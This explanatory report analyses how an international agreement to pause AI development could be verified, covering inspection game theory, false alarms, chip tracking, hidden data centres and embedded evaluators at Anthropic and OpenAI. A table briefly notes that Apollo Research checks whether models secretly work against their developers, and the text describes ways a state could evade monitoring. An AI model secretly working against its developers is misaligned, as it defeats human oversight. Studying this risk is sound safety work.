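Suppose, for illustration, that one inspection catches a cheater 60 percent of the time and costs A 0.03, and that A decides whether to inspect at the same time as B decides whether to cheat. No predictable plan is stable. If A always inspects, B complies, and A would do better to save the cost of inspecting. If A never inspects, B cheats, and A would do better to inspect.

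The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each country chooses at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options. If A inspects in a share *p* of periods, B faces a detection probability of 0.6*p*. B is indifferent when this equals 0.32, so A must inspect in about 53 percent of periods.

A's payoffs determine how often B cheats. Catching a cheater raises A's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0, a gain of 0.4. An inspection catches a cheater with probability 0.6, so if B cheats with probability *c*, inspecting is worth 0.6 × 0.4 × *c* to A on average. This equals the inspection's cost of 0.03 when *c* is 12.5 percent.

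A harsher penalty for B would let A inspect less often, but B would still cheat 12.5 percent of the time. Lowering the cost of an inspection from 0.03 to 0.012 would reduce B's cheating to 5 percent of the time, because A would find it worthwhile to inspect on weaker suspicion.

### Announcing the inspection rate

A can do better by publicly committing to inspect slightly more than 53 percent of the time, because B then prefers to comply. A's average payoff rises from about 2.26 to 2.48, and B still gets 2.5.

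Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that only the inspector can use this tactic. The inspector can announce its plan openly, while a country that has promised to comply can't openly threaten to cheat. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, call the tactic leadership and show that it suits inspection problems well.

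Announcing an inspection rate can't make up for poor inspections. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, find that a credible announcement deters cheating with certainty only if each inspection is likely enough to detect it. With Gan's payoffs, inspections that catch fewer than 32 percent of cheaters don't deter B even if A inspects in every period.

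Once B complies, each inspection lowers A's payoff by 0.03 and finds nothing, so A is tempted to skip some. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes a way to prevent this. A roulette wheel or similar device, with odds that both sides can verify, determines when A inspects, so B would notice if A ignored the result.

### Inspections that run out

The superpowers were bargaining over a fixed number of visits. A fixed number also lets the inspected side count the visits and cheat safely after the last one.

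Suppose an inspector has one visit for three periods, a visit always detects cheating, and the penalty for cheating is as large as the gain. Under von Stengel's formulas, the inspector should visit in the first period with a probability of 25 percent, in the second with 25 percent, and in the third with 50 percent. If the inspector announces this plan, the other country will comply until the visit is over and then cheat if any periods remain, which happens half the time.

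Now suppose there are ten suspicious tremors a year. By the same formulas, the other country can cheat safely in about 48 percent of years if the inspector has three visits, but in only 4 percent if it has seven. The disagreement over whether to allow three or seven inspections could therefore have mattered a great deal.

Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the frequency of inspections instead of their number, and use a public random device to schedule them. The inspector might then visit twice in a row, but it would never run out of visits. An AI agreement should probably do the same, because a developer that knew it had passed its last inspection of the year could start a secret project the next day.

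### When honest countries fail inspections

So far, inspectors have never accused an honest country. Let *e* be the false-alarm rate, the chance that they do, and suppose that any alarm restarts the race. An honest country then gets C − *e*(C − R) on average, and a cheater gets T − *q*(T − R). Honesty pays only if

*q*(T − R) − *e*(C − R) ≥ T − C.

Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, derives a more general version of this condition for nuclear test treaties. With Gan's payoffs it becomes 2.2*q* − 1.5*e* ≥ 0.7. If inspections catch 60 percent of cheaters, honesty pays at any false-alarm rate up to about 41 percent. If they catch only 40 percent, the limit is 12 percent. (Gan's model has no false alarms, so these limits and the examples below combine Gan's payoffs with illustrative error rates.)

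An agreement can satisfy this condition and still not last. If B faces one inspection a year with a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the agreement has a 59 percent chance of surviving for five years. If A also faces the same inspections, the chance falls to 35 percent, even if neither country cheats.

Technology with both civilian and military uses makes the problem worse. *Dual Use Deception*, an article in *International Organization*, argues that states need higher levels of detection when a weapon looks like a civilian product. Data centres that train banned models may look much like those that serve customers. If this resemblance raised the false-alarm rate to 30 percent, inspectors would have to catch at least 52 percent of cheaters for honesty to be the better choice.

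Inspectors can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, but then they catch fewer cheaters. The table shows five possible settings for one inspection system.

| Cheaters caught (*q*) | False alarms (*e*) | Payoff from honesty | Payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| 40% | 3% | 2.46 | 2.32 |
| 60% | 10% | 2.35 | 1.88 |
| 80% | 30% | 2.05 | 1.44 |
| 95% | 70% | 1.45 | 1.11 |

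The fourth setting makes cheating least attractive compared with honesty, but the second also deters it and burdens an honest country much less. Weissenberger's optimum is likewise the setting that deters cheating with the fewest false alarms. It leaves no room for error, so he suggests that some caution is natural. If T were 3.5 instead of 3.2, a country would gain by cheating at the second setting but not at the third.

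Weissenberger also considers an inspector that doesn't know what kind of country it faces. Some countries would comply without inspections, and others would cheat whatever the inspector did. If the inspector is confident enough that the country would comply anyway, it may do best not to inspect, because any alarm would probably be false.

### Should anyone act on an alarm?

Suppose that 5 percent of countries cheat, and that inspectors catch a cheater with probability *q* = 0.6 and wrongly accuse an honest country with probability *e* = 0.1. Out of 1,000 countries, 50 cheat and inspectors catch 30 of them. Inspectors also wrongly accuse 95 of the 950 honest countries, so about three in four of the 125 alarms are false.

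Bayes' rule combines the strength of the evidence with how likely cheating seemed beforehand. Here, an alarm is six times as likely if a country is cheating, but honest countries outnumber cheaters by 19 to 1.

O'Neill shows that better inspections can make an alarm less convincing, because they deter most of the cheating. In one of his examples, a better test reduces the chance of cheating from 53 to 12 percent, and the chance that an alarm is correct from 63 to 50 percent. The inspecting country is still better off. O'Neill was replying to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to leave as little ambiguity as possible, and he argued that this was the wrong standard.

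Doubtful alarms create a problem for deterrence. If an alarm has a 24 percent chance of being right, A's payoff is 1.0 if it races and 0.24 × 0.6 + 0.76 × 2.5, or about 2.04, if it ignores the alarm. A would therefore rather ignore the alarm, and if B expects that, the alarm won't deter B from cheating.

A prefers to race only if it is at least 79 percent sure that B cheated. With these error rates, an alarm would make A that sure only if B cheated about 38 percent of the time. So if both countries usually keep the agreement, A can't be relied on to restart the race after a single alarm unless it has bound itself to do so.

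Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector announces its procedures in advance, and conclude that the other side will then comply even though false alarms are possible. O'Neill is sceptical of such commitments. He argues that a sensible government would not accuse a country it believed innocent, and so destroy a treaty it valued, unless something forced it to keep its word.

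### Second inspections and smaller penalties

One remedy is for A to repeat the same inspection after an alarm and respond only if the second inspection also raises an alarm. A then catches 36 percent of cheaters and wrongly accuses 1 percent of honest countries, which is just enough to deter B. But a confirmed alarm has only a 65 percent chance of being right, so A would still prefer to ignore it.

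A more thorough second inspection would help more. Suppose it confirms 90 percent of real violations and only 2 percent of false alarms. Together, the two inspections catch 54 percent of cheaters and wrongly flag 0.2 percent of honest countries. Then 93 percent of confirmed alarms are real violations, and A would want to act on one. O'Neill gives the example of a test-ban treaty that allows inspectors to drill for radioactivity wherever seismic instruments detect a possible explosion.

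These calculations assume that the two inspection teams make mistakes independently. If an unusual but legal computing job looked like banned training to both teams, the second inspection would add little. The second team should therefore use a different kind of evidence where possible.

A can also respond less severely. Suppose its response costs B only a fraction *g* of what a full restart of the race would. Honesty then pays if

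*g*[*q*(T − R) − *e*(C − R)] ≥ T − C.

With a *q* of 0.6 and an *e* of 0.1, a response about 60 percent as severe as a full restart is enough to deter cheating. An honest country's average loss from false alarms falls from 0.15 to 0.09. A treaty could respond in several steps, starting with more frequent inspections and moving to temporary cuts in the suspect's computing power. The early steps mainly improve the evidence, so the later ones have to be severe enough to deter cheating.

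### Punishments that end

The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in 1984. Members of a cartel agree to limit their output to keep prices high, but each sees only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand is weak. In Green and Porter's model, the firms respond to a low price with a price war of fixed length and then return to the agreement, so price wars happen even though nobody cheats.

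The same idea could apply to a pause. This example treats Gan's payoffs as yearly and assumes each country values next year's payoff at 0.9 times this year's. Only B faces inspections, with a *q* of 0.6 and an *e* of 0.1. B keeps the full 3.2 in the year it cheats, and an alarm starts a race the following year.

| Length of the race after an alarm | Does it deter B? | Average yearly payoff if B is honest |
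|---|---|---|
| 1 year | No | – |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.28 |
| Permanent | Yes | 1.79 |

A two-year race is long enough to deter B and harms an honest country much less than a permanent one. If there were one false alarm per ten years of restraint on average, the countries would spend about a sixth of their time racing.

Limited punishments also partly solve the problem of doubtful alarms. If both countries expect an alarm to start a two-year race, each does best by racing then, even if it is sure that B was honest. But as with a grim trigger, both would gain by calling off the race, which weakens the threat.

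The comparison with cartels is limited because firms can return to their old prices after a price war, whereas countries can't easily undo two years of AI progress. In that time, one of them might gain a decisive lead or lose control of a system, and any new pause would begin with more dangerous technology. Responses that don't involve more AI development are safer, provided they harm a cheater enough to deter cheating.

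### When better detection backfires

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds several "paradoxes of information" in arms control. One is that countries use verification technology less often as it improves. This happens in the example with simultaneous choices. If an inspection catches 90 percent of cheaters instead of 60, A needs to inspect in only 35 percent of periods instead of 53 to keep B indifferent between cheating and complying.

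The overall chance of detection stays at 32 percent, so a breakout is as likely to succeed as before. But B cheats less often, in about 8 percent of periods instead of 12.5 percent, because each inspection is now more valuable to A. To stop more of the breakouts that still occur, A would have to keep inspecting at the old rate, which would raise the chance of detection to 48 percent.

A better test can lead to more cheating. O'Neill gives an example in which a new test catches slightly more cheaters than the old one and produces half as many false alarms. The inspecting country responds by accusing less readily. Its false-alarm rate falls from 24 to 10 percent, and its chance of catching a cheater falls from 46.7 to 46.2 percent. Because the other country is now slightly less likely to be caught, its probability of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent. Both countries still prefer the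 new test.

This result depends on O'Neill's assumption that a false accusation does no harm to an honest country. If a false accusation restarts a race, an honest country has a lot to lose, so fewer false alarms make honesty more attractive. With Gan's payoffs and the same error rates, cheating would be better than honesty under the old test (2.17 against 2.14) but worse under the new one (2.18 against 2.35). The paradox is therefore less of a worry for an agreement to slow AI development, where false alarms could be very harmful.

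Secrecy is a more serious concern. An article in War on the Rocks argues that better analysis of monitoring data helps inspectors detect cheating but also lets them infer more about a country's legitimate secrets. If the country limits inspectors' access to protect those secrets, some uncertainty about its compliance returns.

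## What can inspectors of AI development see?

The chance of catching a secret AI project depends on the traces it leaves. A large project needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and people who know about it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides the ways of checking into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected country, such as satellites; those that need its permission, such as visits; and those that depend on rules about the chips themselves.

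### What nuclear inspectors achieved

Under the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, states declare their nuclear material and where they keep it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the material, check the layout of the facilities and install cameras. To find undeclared facilities, they rely on their own limited information and tips from national intelligence agencies.

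Undeclared facilities caused most of the failures of nuclear inspections. Baker recounts that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. The IAEA did not approve its model for wider inspection powers until 1997, six years after the Gulf War exposed the Iraqi programme. Baker adds that every weapons programme with a facility that inspectors missed was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb.

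The IAEA plans its inspections with the aim of detecting within about a month if a state diverts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, roughly enough for a first bomb. AI has no agreed equivalent of that quantity. No treaty inspections of AI chips have taken place either, so there is no track record for estimating how likely inspectors would be to detect a violation.

Baker thinks AI inspections could become about as manageable as nuclear ones, but only with preparation. Engineers would need to develop ways to check chips without revealing their users' secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited system that they could expand quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with missiles, allowing inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

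### Counting and locating chips

An agreement could require each country to declare its advanced AI chips and their locations. Inspectors could compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records and check serial numbers on site, which needs no new technology. New chips would be the easiest to count, because a few factories make most of them.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. As this wide range shows, outsiders can know little about a country's stock of chips without inspections.

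Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by having a trusted server send it a signal and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. This can rule out a distant country but can't identify a building, and it doesn't work if the chip is disconnected. Nvidia built optional location software of this kind in 2025. Using it to enforce a treaty would require chips that their owners can't tamper with.

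### How small could a hidden data centre be?

Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment and power lines of a large data centre, and infrared sensors can pick up its waste heat. Electricity records help too, if the country shares them. These methods already work for the largest sites, but they reveal little about what the chips are doing. Training can make a site's power use rise and fall in a recognisable pattern, but the operator can smooth this out with batteries or dummy computations.

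A cheater training a large AI model in secret would have to hide a site that uses a lot of electricity. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, uses about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included, so a site with 10,000 of them would need about 14 megawatts, as much as about 12,000 American homes. At typical efficiency, those chips could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of that year, in about two months. A site of that size would be easy to notice in a field but might not be in an industrial district.

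As algorithms improve, a project needs fewer chips and so a smaller site. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same project would need only 1,250 chips after two years and about 160 after four. The estimate is uncertain. The number after two years would be about 360 if the halving time were 5 months, the low end of the paper's range, and about 3,000 if it were 14 months, the high end.

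Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, drafted a treaty in 2025 that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. A cluster of that size uses about 22 kilowatts, far too little to pick out from space, so inspectors would have to find it through sales records or informants.

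A cheater could also split training across several sites. Ordinary training needs fast connections because the chips constantly exchange results. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training, with no loss of performance. Their models were small, but the method could let a cheater replace one 14-megawatt site with 20 sites of 0.7 megawatts each.

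Dividing a project among several sites doesn't always help to hide it, because finding one site may expose the rest. Suppose investigators have a 50 percent chance of finding a project housed at one large site. If the cheater instead divides it among 20 small sites, and investigators have an independent 5 percent chance of finding each, they have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. Dividing the project lowers the chance of detection only if the chance of finding each small site is below about 3.4 percent.

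### Checking what the chips computed

Inspectors at a declared data centre need to know whether its chips served customers or trained a banned model. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a record of each training run, including its data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then sample chips at random, match the fingerprints to the record, and repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the record is genuine.

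Random sampling makes these inspections practical. If a country has a million declared chips and uses 1 percent of them for banned training, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the chips used for it. The same sample size would work for ten million chips if the share were still 1 percent. The method assumes that the fingerprints survive on the chips and that the country can't predict which chips inspectors will choose.

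Current chips don't keep such logs in a form that their owners can't alter. Training has also become harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Producing the attempts takes much of the computing power and looks a lot like running a finished model for customers. Inspectors also can't detect a project that runs on undeclared chips by checking the records of declared ones.

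### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

People can reveal what a project is for. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over documents and admitted to a crash programme that years of inspections had not uncovered. The 1990 programme aimed to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection.

Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start without new technology, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how safe they feel. If each member of a hidden project has a 0.5 percent chance per year of informing on it, a project with 200 members has a 63 percent chance of exposure within a year. With 50 members, the chance falls to 22 percent. As AI takes over more research, a secret project will need fewer people, so these methods may become less effective as the danger grows.

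Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and track purchases. They found Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow before Iran declared it in 2009. But an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it knows something, and other countries may not believe the claim without the evidence. Its tips are most useful when inspectors have the right to visit the suspected site.

Since every method has gaps, an agreement would need several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One consists of security features inside the chips, two are monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If the layers failed independently and a cheater had an even chance of getting past each one, it would get past all six less than 2 percent of the time. But an undeclared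 site would escape every layer that monitors declared chips at once. According to the paper, engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024), a report for MIRI, surveys ways to check compliance with three example policies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the studies, makes pessimistic assumptions about both technology and politics. This is sensible, because a method that works only with cooperative governments would fail when verification was most needed.

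### When inspections help an attacker

A country may refuse inspections even if it intends to comply. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the inspected country's security. If proving compliance requires more transparency than is safe for that country, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would save money by arming less.

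In the 1990s, Iraq had to prove that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which meant opening military and security sites to inspectors. In December 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and their targets included Saddam Hussein's security services. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on those services. Iraq had largely given up its weapons by then, but its obstruction of the inspections looked like proof that it was hiding them.

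The American-Soviet missile agreement of 1972 avoided this problem. It limited launchers for long-range missiles, and each side could count the other's silos by satellite. Knowing where the silos were did not make a disarming attack feasible, because many missiles were in hardened silos or on submarines at sea. The two countries could therefore prove their compliance without becoming much more vulnerable.

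Data centres are more exposed than submarines. A list of their locations would help an enemy plan an attack, and an inspector inside could steal a model or look for weaknesses to exploit later. Baker considers the risk of disclosing locations manageable, since nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy sites and the superpowers shared the locations of their weapon bases. The largest data centres are also already easy to see. The work inside them is more sensitive, because a rival that learned the methods behind a leading model could build one itself.

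### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Nuclear scientists have worked on a similar problem. A treaty might require a country to show that an object is a real warhead without revealing its design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed sending neutrons through the warhead into detectors that its owner had secretly preloaded with the negative of the expected image. A real warhead would cancel out the negative and leave a blank result, while a fake would leave a visible pattern. Physicists tested the idea on metal cubes in 2016, but no treaty has used it.

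The nearest equivalent for AI is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation followed certain rules without revealing anything else about it. Such proofs are still far too slow for the largest models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) reports that proving a single training step took 15 minutes for a model with 10 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns. The largest models have 100,000 times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps.

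Secure hardware is faster. It uses a protected part of a chip to sign a statement about which program it ran, without revealing the data. Some AI chips on the market can already do this, but researchers showed in October 2025 that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract the signing keys from servers. The attack requires physical access to the servers, but a government can get that at any data centre on its territory.

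A third option is a small computer cluster that both sides help to build and guard. The inspected country would load its records into the cluster, which would repeat parts of the training and report only whether the results matched the records. This needs less new mathematics, but each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the equipment.

### METR at Anthropic

Inspection inside companies has moved faster than inspection between countries. In September 2026, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, calling them "the key step for *verifiability* of any pacing commitments." On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR now had employee-like access.

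The team has six members, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, and METR may state publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

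METR had already been working there since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an eleven-week assessment by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

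The public can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not just the categories it had announced in October. It said it removed confidential details because they could help rival developers move faster.

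METR could still publish conclusions that Anthropic might not have liked. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points to a gap between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report that only someone with inside access could have noticed. The public version put the acceleration from AI at "not yet" a factor of 2, while the private version described a factor above 2 as plausible.

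Anthropic does not pay METR, but it pays another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool and that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

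### Four assessors at OpenAI

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table summarises their work, based mostly on the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months, with selected models and training data |
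| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from during training, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models and their unedited reasoning |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded researchers, who report mainly to OpenAI's own staff |

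These terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

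Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may explain publicly how the conditions limited its work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

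### Why pace is harder to verify than safety practice

An evaluator can often check a safety practice with a few documents and interviews. If a company has promised to test every model before using it internally, the evaluator only has to find out whether it did. But the pace of development has to be estimated, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how uncertain that estimate can be.

METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

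Suppose an agreement set a maximum rate of progress and evaluators could measure it with the same relative error as in METR's main estimate. To keep the chance of accusing a company exactly at the limit to 2.5 percent, they would have to ignore any measured rate less than about 37 percent above the limit. They would then catch a company that was 25 percent over the limit only 29 percent of the time, slightly too rarely to deter cheating with Gan's payoffs. They would almost always catch a company progressing at twice the limit. Evaluators could therefore deter only large violations.

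The measurement is also slow. METR needed about a year of scores to measure the change, and a company that broke an agreement could gain a large lead in that time. The company could also keep its best model out of the measurements.

Limits on inputs would be easier to check. An evaluator with access to a company's computing records could tell within days whether the company was using more than an agreed share of its compute for capability research, although the evaluator would still have to judge which projects counted. But Anthropic says compute and training information is too commercially sensitive to publish, so rivals would have to accept the evaluator's verdict without seeing the evidence.

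METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping an agreement without passing on secrets. Its current assignment at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in one training run, not the company's overall speed. To check an agreement, METR would need OpenAI to widen that access and let it report on models OpenAI uses only internally, where a hidden lead would first appear.

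An embedded evaluator also sees only the company that invited it. It can't tell whether a government is running a separate project elsewhere, so an agreement between countries would still need chip counts, informants and the right to visit suspicious sites.

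## How long can a verified pause last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how much time a country has to respond to a rival's secret AI project, and how that time changes during a pause. In the main example, two countries stop improving their AI once it can do the work of machine-learning engineers, and plan to restart after 36 months. Meanwhile, they continue their safety research, and inspectors look for secret projects.

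Gan's simulations show why a long pause is attractive. If both countries race, the chance that one of them causes a catastrophe is 80 percent. A joint pause of 12 months lowers it to 27 percent, 24 months to 7 percent, and 36 months to 2.3 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once one country has AI that surpasses human scientists, perhaps because that country can then protect everyone else. If the other country's project remains dangerous, the risk is still 79 percent after a 24-month pause, compared with 99 percent in a race.

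### How long a halted leader stays ahead

A laggard advances through its own research and by absorbing what the leader has already discovered, for example by copying published methods. Gan calls the second source diffusion. If the leader halts, the laggard catches up after

*T*\* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ* months,

where *G* is the gap in capability when the leader halts, *a* is the speed of the laggard's own research, and *δ* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month.

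Suppose the gap is 100 units, the laggard's own research adds 3.4 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the gap each month. At first the laggard gains 16.7 units a month, which would close the gap in six months. But it has less left to copy as it gets closer, so after six months the gap is still 31 units and the laggard is gaining only 7.5 units a month. It catches up after 12 months, twice as long as it would have taken at its initial pace.

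Gan chose these times to match the AI Futures Project's estimates of the American lead and of how long China would take to catch up. The two estimates are consistent only if diffusion supplies most of the laggard's initial progress. In Gan's full model, where research speeds up as computing power and capability grow, diffusion's share is 81 percent. Nobody has measured this share directly. In the simple formula, it falls from 94 percent with a four-month lead to 58 percent with an eight-month lead.

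### Where the payoffs come from

Gan builds the four payoffs from the danger of catastrophe, control over advanced AI and the cost of development. A country values survival at 1 and sole control at a further 4, and loses both in a catastrophe.

| Outcome for a country | Chance of catastrophe | Share of control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (C) | 10% | Half | 0.2 | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 |
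| It alone advances (T) | 20% | All | 0.8 | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | Half | 0.8 | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 |
| It alone holds back (S) | 20% | None | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

Each country gains 1.5 from mutual restraint compared with a race, with 0.9 coming from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from spending less on development. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

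### Enough monitoring to deter, but not too much to accept

The response window *w* is the number of months the other country has to detect and answer a breakout before it succeeds. For a breakout by the laggard, Gan sets *w* equal to the catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's program. If inspectors would discover a secret project at a rate of *m* per month, the project escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−*mw*).

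As in the simpler inspection game, a cheater must face at least a 32 percent chance of discovery in time. This requires

*m* ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/*w* = 0.383/*w*.

Monitoring at rate *m* costs each country *ηm*, and Gan sets *η* at 27. Both countries will agree to pay only if

*m* ≤ (C − R)/*η* = 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056.

The two conditions are compatible only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would leave each country with a lower payoff than racing. At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months and deterrence reduces each country's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, still well above the 1.0 from racing.

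### Why the time runs out

During the pause, the gap in capability stays the same but both countries keep adding chips. Gan again assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that research speed doubles each time computing power quadruples. A secret project that starts a year into the pause can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that starts on the first day.

| Months into the pause | Time for the laggard to catch up (months) | Payoff after paying for enough monitoring | Better than racing? |
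|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but both countries would refuse to pay for it. Someone who watched only the countries' AI systems would see no warning, because the leader would be as far ahead as on the first day of the pause.

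A fixed standard for detection also becomes outdated. Finding a secret project within ten months is soon enough at the start of the pause, but a year later, a laggard with such a project would overtake the leader before the ten months were up.

Several changes would move the deadline:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
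| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Halving the cost of monitoring is enough to sustain the pause until month 31.8, when only about four months remain. A laggard that broke out after that could not catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. A government that wants a long pause should therefore invest in cheap inspection technology before it signs an agreement.

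Matched safety research makes the pause itself more valuable. Gan assumes that the laggard normally learns half as much about safety as the leader, then considers an agreement that requires it to learn just as much. In the simulations, the agreement cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by 32 percent. Applying the same cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoff table raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Breaking out is then less tempting and each country is willing to pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. Inspectors would have to verify the safety research too, and the benefit disappears if that raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

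### When the rivals are nearly equal

The laggard in the main example depends heavily on copying. A laggard with more chips of its own is harder to deter because its own research, unlike copying, doesn't slow as the gap closes. If it had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months by cheating at the start of the pause. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

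If the countries are also equal in capability, a cheater is ahead as soon as it starts. The agreement can then survive only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan measures the lead a cheater would need as a number of months of full-speed progress from the level at which the countries paused.

| Lead that would be decisive | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
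| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

In the last row, a cheater's lead becomes decisive only once it has AI that surpasses human scientists. In that case, equal countries can keep the agreement longer than the unequal countries in the main example. Equality makes a pause harder mainly when a modest lead would let one country overpower the other.

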